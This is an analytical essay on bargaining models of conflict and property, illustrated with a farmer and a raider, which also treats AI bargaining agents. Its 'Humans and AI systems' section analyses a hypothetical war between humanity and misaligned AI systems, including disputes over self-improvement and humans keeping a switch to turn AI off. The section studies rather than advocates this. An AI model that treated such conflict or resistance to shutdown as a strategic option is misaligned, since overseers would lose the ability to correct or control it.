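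The players also need not reach an equilibrium. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants arranging a meeting for people who prefer different times. Each assistant wrongly expects the other's program to hold out for its own time but yield to an opponent that will never budge. Given that belief, it is sensible for each to submit a program that never budges, and so the meeting doesn't take place.

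DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) drops the assumption of equilibrium altogether. The model has two phases. In the first, each agent can bind itself to some limits on how it will bargain, prepare by thinking or building new abilities, and open or close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments. In the second, the agents state their demands and what they will do if the talks fail. An agent may leave its final policy open while it gathers information, and the two agents need not commit at the same time.

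Closing a channel has the same purpose as not being at home when the racketeer calls. An agent that can't yet prove it will follow a sophisticated policy may refuse to hear about the other agent's commitments until it can, so that the other gains nothing by rushing to commit first. DiGiovanni warns that the other agent may do the same. Even though the model assumes that all commitments are fully believable and that neither agent has private information, the agents can still lock in incompatible demands and fight. More capable agents don't necessarily bargain better, at least when each has to guess what the other is committing to.

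### Making failure cheaper without changing who wins

Even if we can't predict how two agents will bargain, we might find a change that leaves both better off however they bargain. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced this idea in 2022 under the name "safe Pareto improvement". DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate it with two parties about to go to war over territory. The parties could instead tell their representatives to hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting the land as it would have of winning the war.

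In a lottery with the same odds as their fight, the raider wins all 10 sacks with probability 0.75 and so expects 7.5 sacks, compared with 6 from fighting. The farmer expects 2.5 instead of 2. Neither has to admit anything about how the talks would have gone. But they need a way to make the loser accept the result, and a raider who loses the lottery is still strong enough to attack.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld work out a less obvious case using the game of chicken. Each player either dares or swerves, with the payoffs in the middle column below. Player 2 can also concede, which would give player 1 a payoff of 8, but he would never do so because swerving is always better for him. Instead of playing directly, the players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper. They bind themselves to turn each pair of slips into real actions and payments, some of which use the concession. This produces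 the payoffs on the right.

| Choices (player 1, player 2) | Original game | Game with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This preserves the trade-offs between daring and swerving, so the players have no reason to choose differently. In the equilibrium where both randomise, for example, each dares one time in six in either game. If the agreement had only softened the crash from −9 to −2 and left the other payoffs alone, each would dare two times in five. A safety measure that makes conflict less harmful can easily encourage it, and the extra payments to those who swerve are meant to prevent this.

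In 2017 Tobias Baumann made a related proposal, which is to give a bargaining agent a surrogate goal. A farmer might send an agent to the talks who cares as much about a scarecrow as about the farm. The raider can then threaten the scarecrow and still get his 10 sacks, and if the talks fail he burns the scarecrow instead of the farm. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends the method partly because it doesn't harm the party making the threat and nobody has to assess who has the stronger position. The method works only if the raider believes that the agent really cares about the scarecrow.

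Agents might reject such arrangements for fear of looking soft. DiGiovanni and colleagues study programs that predict the outcome of their default plans, then switch to something better for both players if both programs name the same alternative. A player does at least as well with such a program as without one, if it is certain that others won't punish a willingness to renegotiate. Under similar assumptions, each player can also secure the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. For the two assistants, that means meeting at a third time, which neither prefers but which is better than not meeting. The guarantee does little for the farmer, because an efficient division of the harvest can leave him with 2 sacks or fewer, and he can expect 2 from a fight.

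Safe Pareto improvements start from whatever would have happened without them, including the effects of force. By definition, they can't move the farmer towards the 12 sacks he would have under a court, because that would leave the raider worse off. A strong agent might agree to them for the same reason. They also don't reduce the incentive to become stronger. If the lottery's odds depend on the two sides' relative arms, each extra percentage point in the chance of winning is worth 0.1 sacks to the raider, compared with 0.08 in a fight that destroys part of the prize.

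## Why the parties may fight although a deal would leave both better off

When the raider gives no help, he and the farmer have 10 sacks to divide, and a fight would destroy 2 of them. Any tribute between 6 and 8 sacks leaves both better off than fighting, so it is not obvious why they would fight.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when both would be better off with a deal. He thought that most explanations of war fail to answer this. Nobody stops states from fighting, and a state may well expect to gain more from a war than the war costs, but there can still be a deal that both sides prefer. In his example, two players can split $100 by agreement, or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69.

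To generalise, let the prize be worth 1, let p be A's chance of winning, and let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be what fighting costs each side. Both sides prefer a deal that gives A the share x if

$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B.$$

The width of this range equals the parties' combined losses from fighting. A large gap in strength shifts the range in favour of the stronger party but doesn't eliminate it.

Fearon found two explanations convincing. Each side may know things it has reason to hide from the other, or the sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. He thought a war could also break out because the prize can't be divided, but that this was seldom important.

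### Private information and the reason to bluff

If both players feel certain of winning the $100, each expects $80 from a fight after costs, and no split satisfies them both. But rational people with the same information should estimate the same odds. If they disagree, each must know something the other doesn't, and they could avoid a costly fight by sharing what they know. Fearon asks why they fail to do so.

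Suppose the raider demands a tribute, and the farmer either pays or fights. Most farmers win one fight in four, but three in ten have armed men hiding in the barn and win half the time. An ordinary farmer expects 2 sacks from a fight and a prepared one expects 4. If the raider demands 6 sacks, both kinds of farmer pay. If he demands 8, ordinary farmers pay and prepared ones fight, which leaves him 4 sacks on average. The larger demand therefore brings him

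$$0.7 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 4 = 6.8$$

sacks. He does better to make it, although it leads to a fight three times in ten.

A prepared farmer would like to tell the raider that there are men hidden in the barn. But an ordinary farmer would say the same thing, so the raider learns nothing from it. Showing him the men would be more convincing, but it would spoil the ambush.

Fearon reports that before the war of 1904 between Japan and Russia, the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused any real compromise. Japan had far better intelligence about the forces in the region, but it couldn't explain how it meant to win without making a win less likely. In July 1914, German leaders gave little weight to Russian warnings over Serbia because they had expected "some blustering" from St Petersburg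 whether or not Russia would fight.

Actions are more convincing than words when they are harmful or risky to the party taking them. A government that mobilises its army in public will find it hard to back down, so a government that didn't mean to fight would be reluctant to mobilise. But mobilising is convincing largely because it makes war more likely.

A mediator might do better than a raider who sets the terms himself. In *Conflict and the Social Contract*, Bester and Wärneryd (2006) asked when any procedure could guarantee peace between two sides unsure of each other's strength. Such a procedure has to leave both kinds of farmer with the same amount, since otherwise every farmer would claim to be the kind that gets more. It must therefore leave the farmer at least 4 sacks. The raider wins 67.5 per cent of fights on average, so he needs at least 5.4. These add up to 9.4, so a mediator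 could keep the peace by proposing a tribute of 5.7 sacks, for example, whereas the raider would demand 8.

If a fight destroyed only 1 sack, a prepared farmer would need 4.5 sacks and the raider about 6.1. Together they would need more than the 10 sacks available, so no procedure could rule out a fight. Fights are therefore harder to prevent when they destroy less. In this model, an equal split always prevents a fight that would destroy more than half of the prize.

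Private information explains the start of a war better than it explains the war's length. Powell (2006) notes in *War as a Commitment Problem* that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the two sides usually know each other well. In the standard models of private information, a state that knew exactly what its opponent would accept would always offer it, however large the concession. Powell points out, however, that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

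*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. States nearly always have something to hide, and whether a particular dispute ends in war may be a matter of chance. In the example, every raider makes the same demand for the same reasons, and seven in ten get their tribute without a fight. The theory can be used to identify what raises the risk of a fight, but not to predict which demands will lead to one.

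### Power compared with existing holdings

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether equal or unequal power is better for peace. One school argues that evenly matched states deter each other. Another argues that a weak state won't fight a much stronger one, and that the stronger one has no need to fight. Studies of past wars have supported each view, and at least one found no relation between the balance of power and war.

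Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, concluded that both schools focused on the wrong factor. In his model, two parties take turns making offers, and either can break off and try to take everything. Each knows its own cost of fighting but not the other's. Powell calls a party dissatisfied if it expects more from a fight than from the deal they would reach if force were impossible. Because fighting is costly, at most one of them can be dissatisfied. If neither is, they don't fight. If one is, the other makes it an offer, weighing how much more it would give up in a larger concession against the risk that a smaller one leads to a fight.

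When a deal would only move existing goods around, the parties would leave things as they are if neither could use force. Whether they fight then depends on how far each party's power differs from its share of the goods. Suppose a farmer and a raider hold 10 fields between them and a fight would ruin 2. A raider who wins three fights in four expects 6 fields from fighting. If he already holds 7, he has no reason to attack, and neither does the farmer, who holds 3 and expects 2. If the two are evenly matched instead, each expects 4 fields from a fight. The farmer, who still holds 3, then has reason to demand more, which puts the pair at risk of fighting.

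If the parties are risk-neutral, a fight never becomes less likely as the mismatch between power and holdings grows. Powell found exceptions when the parties dislike risk and their situations differ enough. An agent that has recently become strong but owns little is therefore more dangerous than an equally strong agent that has long owned a great deal. A large enough concession can satisfy the newly strong agent, but if its strength is still growing, it may soon have reason to ask for more.

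### Promises that nobody can enforce

Some prizes, such as a throne, can't be divided. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, since the parties can usually compensate each other with money or take turns. He notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell argued in 2006 that indivisibility is never the real obstacle, because both sides would do better to replace a war over a throne with a lottery at the same odds, as described earlier. If they can't trust the loser to accept the result, they have a commitment problem, meaning that a deal both prefer to fighting fails because one of them can't be held to it later.

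An advantage from striking first can cause the same problem. Suppose the raider wins 90 per cent of the fights he starts and 60 per cent of those the farmer starts. With 8 sacks left after a fight, the raider expects 7.2 from a surprise attack, and the farmer expects 3.2 from one of his own. A deal would have to give them 10.4 sacks in total to ensure that neither gains by attacking, and they have only 10. They could agree on a division that leaves both better off than an open fight, but at least one of them would gain by breaking the agreement with a surprise attack.

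Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages are often large enough to cause a war on their own. European leaders in 1914 overestimated the value of attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thought it more likely that such advantages leave fewer workable deals, which makes other obstacles to agreement worse.

Shifts in power seem to matter more. Suppose A and B divide a resource worth 1 in every period. A war would permanently settle who owns the resource, but would reduce its value to 0.8 in every period from then on. A would win a war now with probability 0.75, but would win a war in any later period with probability only 0.25. Both sides know all this.

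If A attacks now, it can expect 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 per period. If it waits, the most B can offer is the whole resource this period. From next period, B could get 0.6 per period by fighting, so it can't credibly promise to leave A more than 0.4. With a discount factor of δ, A therefore attacks if

$$\frac{0.6}{1-\delta} > 1 + \frac{0.4\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which is true whenever δ is greater than 2/3.

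At δ = 0.9, for example, attacking is worth 6 to A, while the best peace B can credibly offer is worth 4.6. If B could bind itself to give A 0.7 in every period, A would get 7 and B would get 3, instead of the 2 B expects from a war now. B would sign this deal today but would have an incentive to break it next period.

As Fearon points out, a declining state fights because of the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger. A may therefore attack even if it does not fear that B will attack later. In the worked case, A can hope for at most 0.4 per period. If B bargained as hard as possible, it would leave A only the 0.2 that A could then get by fighting, so A would attack at any discount factor above one half.

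The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning fell from 0.75 to 0.25 in equal steps over five periods, B could leave A the whole resource in each of those periods. A would then attack only if its discount factor exceeded about 0.92.

Powell gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Let $M_A$ and $M_B$ be what each side can secure by fighting, and V the value of everything there is to divide. Bargaining fails if

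$$\delta M_B(\text{next}) - M_B(\text{now}) > V - M_A(\text{now}) - M_B(\text{now}).$$

The left side measures how much stronger B is about to become, and the right side is the surplus from not fighting. At δ = 0.9, the left side is 3.4 and the right side is 2. If the parties are very patient and a war destroys a fifth of the resource, any sudden shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to cause a war.

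The thing in dispute may itself be a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some small islands from Finland to help defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons the Finns refused was that they couldn't trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. But if each piece of land changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the weaker side can concede land gradually without either side having reason to fight. The danger is a concession that changes the odds suddenly, such as handing over a mountain pass.

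A rising side can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. Under this practice, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

The parties may also fight because deterring each other is too expensive. Suppose the two sides together spend a quarter of the resource every period on deterrence, and a war would destroy only a fifth. Powell finds that at least one side then does better to fight if both are patient enough, because the winner can stop arming. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government".

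### When the stronger side prefers to fight

In Schaller and Skaperdas's model, a much stronger side can prefer conflict because of the cost of arming, not because either side has private information or expects power to shift. Each side first pays for preparations, such as weapons or lawyers. They then either fight, which takes further effort, or divide the prize by splitting the surplus. A side's strength in a fight depends on both its preparations and its later effort.

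Suppose the prize is worth 100, both sides face the same costs, and one side's efforts count three times as much as the other's. For one middling value of how much preparations matter, the model gives these figures:

| | Stronger, conflict | Weaker, conflict | Stronger, bargaining | Weaker, bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average winnings or share | 90 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| Cost of preparations | 8.1 | 0.9 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
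| Cost of fighting | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| What is left | 72.9 | 0.1 | 65.6 | 15.6 |

If the weaker side expects a fight, it spends almost nothing on preparations, because it will probably lose anyway. If it expects to bargain, it spends ten times as much, because preparations raise its share and it avoids the costs of a fight. The stronger side then has to prepare more and still ends up with a smaller share, so with these costs it prefers conflict once its efforts count about 2.3 times as much as its opponent's. Two equal sides both prefer to bargain by a wide margin.

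The two sides have a total of 81 after bargaining and 73 after conflict, so both would gain if the weaker side could make a binding promise not to arm, but it can't. The stronger side also needs to commit to refusing talks, because once both have prepared for a fight, a last-minute settlement would save them 18 and be hard to turn down. The result therefore applies best to an agent that can make that commitment before either side arms.

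When one side is ten times as effective, even the total is higher under conflict, at about 97 compared with 92. The weaker side has almost given up, so fighting it uses very few resources.

Schaller and Skaperdas observe that every war the United States has fought since it invaded Grenada in 1983 was against a far weaker opponent. This is poor evidence for their theory, because the United States is far stronger than almost any country it could have fought.

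Other models suggest that a large gap in strength helps to keep the peace. Bester and Wärneryd say that their analysis supports this view, which they trace to the historian Geoffrey Blainey. Suppose the raider beats an ordinary farmer 99 per cent of the time and a prepared one 97 per cent of the time, so that the farmer's hidden preparations hardly affect the odds. A mediator could then guarantee peace as long as a fight would destroy at least 1.4 per cent of the crop. In the earlier example, where the gap in strength was smaller, a fight had to destroy about 15 per cent.

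The two results are compatible, because Bester and Wärneryd take each side's strength as given, whereas in the other model the sides choose how much to arm. A large gap in strength makes it easier to settle once the sides have armed, but it can also give the stronger side a reason to rule out settlement before either does. Peace between very unequal sides is not necessarily good for the weaker one, since a farmer who would win only one fight in a hundred will hand over nearly everything to avoid fighting.

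### Humans and AI systems

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025), Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies Fearon's model to a possible conflict between humans and AI systems. The AI systems considered have goals that conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humanity. They would need to act together to some extent, but they would not need a state of their own, since many wars are civil wars.

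He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. They would have no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and a score on a test of AI ability doesn't translate into a chance of victory. The two sides might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Many people may assume that AI systems can never be more than obedient tools, and so see no need to bargain with them. This uncertainty would make bluffing more tempting.

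Goldstein also expects commitment problems, because AI systems may become more capable quickly and in sudden jumps, particularly if they help to improve themselves. The parties are likely to dispute whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether humans may keep a switch that turns them off, and both issues directly affect the balance of power. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even limited permission shifts some power. This seems too pessimistic. In Powell's analysis, small shifts needn't lead to war, so the parties could in principle agree on slow improvement that both can observe. Goldstein's own proposals include capping increases in capability and measuring them better.

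If a war started, it might be hard to limit. Human armies have often stopped at coastlines or spared cities because each side could expect the other to recognise the same limit. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, so there may be fewer such limits to agree on. Goldstein suggests that giving AI systems some physical territory might help.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model humans and AI systems under present law as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. An attack here means permanently disempowering or destroying the other side. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. The two sides could then make many small trades that benefit both, and a war would end those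 trades. The paper argues that a right not to suffer needless harm would do little by comparison, because it would not by itself give either side income that it would lose in a war.

Powell's earlier model is another reason to take the proposal seriously, because an AI system that could win a lot by force but may legally own nothing is an extreme case of a mismatch between power and holdings.

We can use the case of shifting power to estimate how much trade would be needed to prevent a war. Let A be humanity, whose chance of winning falls from 0.75 to 0.25, and let B be the AI systems. Suppose that trade between them adds 0.2 to the resource in every period, raising the total to 1.2, and that a war would end this trade. The AI systems could still get 0.6 per period by fighting later, but they can now credibly leave humans the other 0.6. That is as much as humans could get by attacking at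 once, so they have no reason to attack, however patient they are. A fairly modest amount of trade is therefore enough to prevent this war.

Trade doesn't remove every reason for war. A side that expects an attack may still do better to strike first, since it will lose the trade anyway. Peace then depends on how much each side trusts the other not to attack and how much they gain from trading.

A more serious objection is that the rights are promises. AI systems have to trust humans not to repeal them while humans are stronger, and humans would have to trust AI systems to keep respecting human property if AI systems became stronger. Companies are a poor comparison because no ordinary company can overpower the courts that enforce its contracts. Property could also speed up the shift in power if AI systems spent their income on more computing power, much as a strategic piece of land strengthens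 whoever receives it.

The case for trade is weaker when the power gap is very large. Goldstein leaves out AI systems that are far stronger than humans, because conflict harms the stronger side less as the gap grows. In the worked case, if humans' later chance of winning fell to zero, the AI systems could take 0.8 per period by force. Trade would then have to add 0.4 per period instead of 0.2 to prevent a human attack now. If the AI systems could also win without destroying anything, trade would have to add 0.6. But more capable AI systems are likely to need less from humans, so the gains from trade might well shrink as larger gains became necessary.

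## When the stronger agent gains by holding back

If a raider takes a farmer's entire store of grain, the farmer may not plant the next year. A raider who expects to come back every year may therefore do better to take less, and the farmer can then count on a deal that no court would enforce.

### What makes a deal hold

An agreement is self-enforcing if each party has reason to keep it although no outsider enforces it. For the raider, this means that keeping the deal must be worth at least as much to him as seizing what he can now, plus whatever follows. Write r for his share each season under the deal, S for what he gets in the season he breaks it, and P for what he gets in every season after that. One sack in every season from now on is worth 1/(1 − δ) sacks today, so the condition is

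$$\frac{r}{1-\delta} \ge S + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta \ge \frac{S-r}{S-P}.$$

Suppose the two bring in the 14 sacks together, and the raider can take all of them while the farmer is off his guard. If he does, the farmer never works with him again, and each season after that they fight over the 10 sacks the farmer grows alone. Each fight is worth 6 sacks to the raider. So S is 14 and P is 6, and a deal that gives the raider 9 sacks and the farmer 5 holds if the raider's discount factor is at least 5/8.

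With a court, the raider would get 2 sacks and the farmer 12. Without one, sustaining that division would require a discount factor of 1.5, but a discount factor can't exceed 1. Even a very patient raider would reject the division, because he can get 6 sacks a season by fighting instead of 2.

The discount factor also has to include the chance that the raider loses control of the valley before next season. If he values next season's grain at 0.9 of this season's, but has a 30 per cent chance of losing the valley to a rival gang, his effective discount factor is 0.63 and the deal barely holds. An insecure raider may therefore break a deal that an equally patient but secure raider would keep.

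If the raider is certain to win and fights destroy nothing, P rises to 10. The usual rule then gives him 12 sacks and the farmer 2, and a discount factor of only 0.5 is enough for this deal to last. Deals that reflect strength are easy to sustain because the stronger side already has most of what it could seize. But at δ = 0.9, the most the farmer can keep under any lasting deal falls from 7.2 sacks to 3.6. If the raider learned to grow all 14 sacks on that land without the farmer, no lasting deal would leave the farmer anything.

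### The threat to leave the land fallow

The farmer could punish betrayal more harshly by never planting again. If this left the raider with nothing in every later season, even the court's division would hold at discount factors of about 0.857 or higher. But after a betrayal, the farmer gets 2 sacks a season by planting and fighting and none by leaving the field bare, so his threat to stop planting fails Selten's test.

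A shorter punishment can deter the raider and still be one the farmer would carry out. Suppose the farmer leaves the land fallow for a fixed number of seasons, after which they return to 12 sacks for the farmer and 2 for the raider. If the farmer plants early, the count starts again. When both have a discount factor of 0.95, eight fallow seasons are just enough to deter the raider. The farmer would not plant early, because he would gain 2 sacks but lose the equivalent of about 8 by delaying the return to 12 by a season.

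According to the folk theorem for repeated games, players who are patient enough can sustain any feasible division that gives each of them more than his floor. A player's floor is the most he can guarantee himself when the other tries to minimize his payoff. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a version with credible punishments in 1986.

The theorem assumes that the same parties keep meeting, that each can see when the other has broken the deal, and that the victim can still punish afterwards. It also doesn't specify how patient the parties must be. For this reason, Muthoo (2002), in *A Model of the Origins of Basic Property Rights*, finds the result for almost perfectly patient players of little use, and calculates the discount factors that particular deals need.

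Most farmers would starve well before the eighth fallow season. The raider's floor is zero only because he gets no grain unless the farmer chooses to plant. If the raider can force the farmer to plant, or plant the field himself, his floor is higher and the farmer's threat not to plant no longer deters him.

### Bandits who stay

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) asked why most populous societies have avoided anarchy, although no large society was known to have reached a peaceful order by agreement among its members. He found an answer while reading about Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily, yet they seem to have preferred him to the roving bandits he fought off.

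A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A bandit who can hold a territory gains more by taking a regular share of what people produce and keeping other thieves out, so that people go on producing. Olson called this "the first blessing of the invisible hand".

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned the argument into a formula. Let t be the tax rate and G what the ruler spends on public goods, such as ditches and guards. Let Y(G) be what the territory could produce, and h(t) the fraction of it that people bother to produce at that tax rate. The ruler wants to maximise

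$$t\,h(t)\,Y(G) - G,$$

and at the best choice

$$h(t) + t\,h'(t) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad t\,h(t)\,Y'(G) = 1.$$

Under the first condition, the ruler raises the tax rate, t, until a further increase would lose as much from the smaller harvest as it would gain from taking a larger share of each sack. Under the second, the ruler spends on public goods until the last sack spent brings back one sack in taxes, which happens when it raises the harvest by 1/t sacks.

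Suppose the raider now rules the valley, nobody can resist him, and the farmer grows 10(1 − t) sacks at a tax rate of t. The raider's revenue is highest at a tax of 50 per cent, when the farmer grows 5 sacks and hands over 2.5. At that rate, the raider will pay 1 sack for a ditch only if it adds at least 2 sacks to the harvest. An untaxed farmer would dig any ditch that added more than 1 sack, so ditches that would add between 1 and 2 sacks are worthwhile but never get built.

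Once the crop is in the barn, the raider is tempted to take all 5 sacks instead of half. If the farmer would then stop planting for good, the earlier condition for holding back requires the raider's discount factor to be at least 0.5.

A ruling group that also earns income in the territory has a further reason to keep taxes low. In this example, a group that earns a quarter of all income does best with a tax of one third, and one that earns half does best with no tax. McGuire and Olson prove more generally that a self-interested majority that earns market income always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would, and that it redistributes nothing if its share of that income is large enough.

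In *On the Origins of the State* (2020), Sánchez de la Sierra compares how armed groups in eastern Congo responded to rising demand for two minerals. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide, so armed groups settled at the mines, protected them and charged illegal customs duties on what came out. When demand rose for gold, which is easy to hide, they settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings. There they sold mining permits, levied taxes and set up administrations. An earlier version, *On the origin of states* (2015), describes the evidence, which comes from surveys of households and village elders in 380 war-torn areas.

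People were better off with a stationary bandit from a militia or the Congolese army than without one. This is an easy standard to meet in a war zone, but it is the relevant comparison for Olson's argument.

The same region also provided a test of what happens when a bandit can no longer expect future tax revenue. By 2009, armed groups taxed, administered and protected some remote villages. An international military operation then made it permanently impossible for them to collect taxes there, but left them able to attack. *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka et al., 2021) found that the same groups began violently plundering the villages they had taxed. In the condition above, r had fallen to zero but S had not. A later version, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, treats this as a dilemma for weak states, which can sometimes stop rebels from taxing villagers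 but not from robbing them.

The ruler in Olson's story already has overwhelming force, so a wider gap in strength doesn't weaken his reasons for restraint. He holds back because he needs the farmer's output. If he could rent the same field to a shepherd for the equivalent of 3 sacks a season, he would gain by evicting the farmer.

### When the threat of theft stops people working

The risk of theft discourages work much as a tax does. In Muthoo's model, two neighbours decide each season how much to work and then whether to fight over what they have produced. In a fight, each has a fixed chance of stealing everything the other has. A fight destroys nothing and may end with neither taking anything. The more likely one neighbour is to succeed in stealing, the less the other works.

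Suppose a raider who grows nothing can steal a farmer's crop with probability p, and the farmer responds by growing 10(1 − p) sacks. The raider's average loot is then 10p(1 − p) sacks, which is highest when p is one half. If the raider gets stronger than that, his average loot falls, because the drop in the farmer's harvest outweighs the raider's better chance of stealing it.

If the raids stopped for good, the farmer would grow 10 sacks and the raider would get none. The raider therefore loses from secure property, and however patient he is, he won't respect it without getting something in return. Muthoo uses cases like this to argue against the common view of the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody gains from secure property. He thinks that view applies only when the two sides have similar skills.

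The farmer can change the raider's mind with a regular payment. The table shows which payments would work at a discount factor of 0.9, in sacks per season. (Growing all 10 sacks takes effort that the farmer values at 5, so he won't pay more than that.)

| Raider's chance of stealing the crop | Harvest if raids go on | Average loot | Least payment that keeps the raider honest | Most the farmer would pay |
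|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 4.95 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 5 |

A nearly invincible raider will settle for less than a moderately strong one, because without a deal he can only rob a farmer who has almost stopped farming. Muthoo finds the same tendency more generally. Property is more likely to be secure when the strong side gets better at fighting, but if a weak side gets better, it may start to find theft worthwhile, and existing security can break down.

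I would not lean on this result when the gap in strength is very large, Muthoo's own list of limitations being the reason.

In Muthoo's model, players can steal only each other's output, not the land, the tools or the neighbour himself. But a raider who succeeds 99 times in a hundred at taking the grain can probably take the farm too, and then he won't be left with an empty field if the neighbour stops planting. Muthoo leaves open whether one player could enslave the other and keep him from breaking free.

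Payments between agents don't always lead to secure property. In *Appropriative Conflicts and the Evolution of Property Rights* (2017), Goel and Sen model two communities that choose in each generation how much of their output to protect from seizure. Protection is free, but both must agree to it. The richer community bribes the poorer one to keep the peace, so the poorer one has less to gain from protection. If the gap in resources is wide enough, the poorer community prefers no protection at all, and its refusal can keep both in anarchy permanently. An outsider who imposed secure property would make both better off in the long run, although the first few generations of the poorer community might lose. Each generation cares only about its own consumption, which rules out the patient bargains described above.

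### When victory lasts

Patience restrains the raider only while the farmer can still punish him. If a single fight can remove a rival for good, patience can instead make war more attractive, as in Powell's example of costly deterrence. Garfinkel and Skaperdas had made this argument in 2000, and *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) gives a simple version.

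Two sides compete for a prize worth Y in every period. Neither trusts the other to disarm, so they spend $e_A$ and $e_B$ on arms each period even when they settle. A fight leaves only a fraction φ of that period's prize, but the winner then has the whole prize for ever and no longer needs arms. The two sides fight if

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(e_A + e_B) > (1-\varphi)\,Y.$$

The left side is all the future spending on arms that a war would save, and the right side is what the war would destroy. A higher discount factor raises only the left side.

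Suppose the farmer and the raider contest 10 sacks a season, a fight destroys 2, and each spends half a sack a season on arms. They fight if the discount factor is above two thirds. At a discount factor of 0.6, the raider needs 7.2 sacks a season to stay peaceful and the farmer needs 2.6, so they can settle because the total is 9.8. At 0.7, they need 7.4 and 2.7, a total of 10.1 sacks, which is more than the 10 available.

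In McBride and Skaperdas's model, war can break out between identical sides that can pay each other any amount. Neither side has to be in decline, unlike in Fearon's and Powell's models of war over shifting power. The folk theorem doesn't guarantee that peace can be sustained, because the loser can't punish anybody. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that the hope of lasting dominance kept the First World War going after trench warfare had shown how destructive it would be. They also think civil wars may be harder to settle when people care deeply about salvation or the future of their ethnic group.

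The condition doesn't include the odds of winning, since a stronger side demands a larger share. If the raider needs hardly any arms to keep the farmer subdued, he gains little by getting rid of the farmer, but the farmer gets almost nothing in peace.

It matters much more whether the winner needs the loser. McBride and Skaperdas assume that the prize is the same size with or without the loser, but the farmer and the raider produce 4 extra sacks a season by working together. Arming uses up only 1 sack a season, so a permanent victory would give up 4 sacks a season to save 1. If the extra output fell below 1 sack, a patient enough pair would fight.

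Hoffmann (2007), in *The Social Benefit of War*, questions another assumption in this line of work, that a settlement is safe once both sides have signed it. Each side still has the arms it bought to strengthen its bargaining position and can use them to seize the other's share. In his model of two equal sides, those arms are enough to deter seizure if a unit of arms is at most half as effective in attack as in defence, assuming that the seizure itself destroys nothing.

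Even then, peace may leave both sides worse off than war. Suppose two sides contest 10 sacks, and a war would destroy 2 of them. If both expect war, each spends 2 sacks on arms and ends up with 2 on average. Under a settlement, if attack is a quarter as effective as defence, each spends 2.75 on arms and ends up with 2.25. If attack is half as effective, each spends 3.5 and ends up with 1.5, so both would have done better to fight. War can be the better option because, in Hoffmann's model, it settles ownership for good.

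### Deferring to whoever was there first

Strangers who will never meet again sometimes leave each other's property alone too. Biologists explain similar behaviour in animals with the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, a way of behaving that, once common, no rare alternative can outperform. Yee (2018), in *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, applies this idea to human property.

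In one model, agents meet in random pairs and compete for something worth V to each. "Hawks" always fight, "doves" always retreat, and "possessors" fight for what they hold but retreat from what others hold. Each side wins half of its fights and suffers harm h in every fight. In a population of possessors, an intruder who fights gets V/2 − h on average, while one who retreats gets zero. If h is greater than V/2, the possessor strategy is the only stable one of the three. If h is smaller, fighting is better than retreating, and hawks take over.

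The rule can survive even when very few people own anything, as long as everyone has some chance of being an owner. People without land defer because they would lose more than they gained by fighting, so their deference doesn't show that the arrangement suits them.

Male swallowtail butterflies seem to follow such a rule. They wait for females on hilltops, and an intruder usually leaves after a brief contest. The biologist Larry Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping each in a dark room on its day off. After a couple of weeks, each chased away all comers. When Gilbert released both on the same day, they fought for many minutes and injured each other badly. (A virus killed his butterflies before he could finish the work, and he never published it.)

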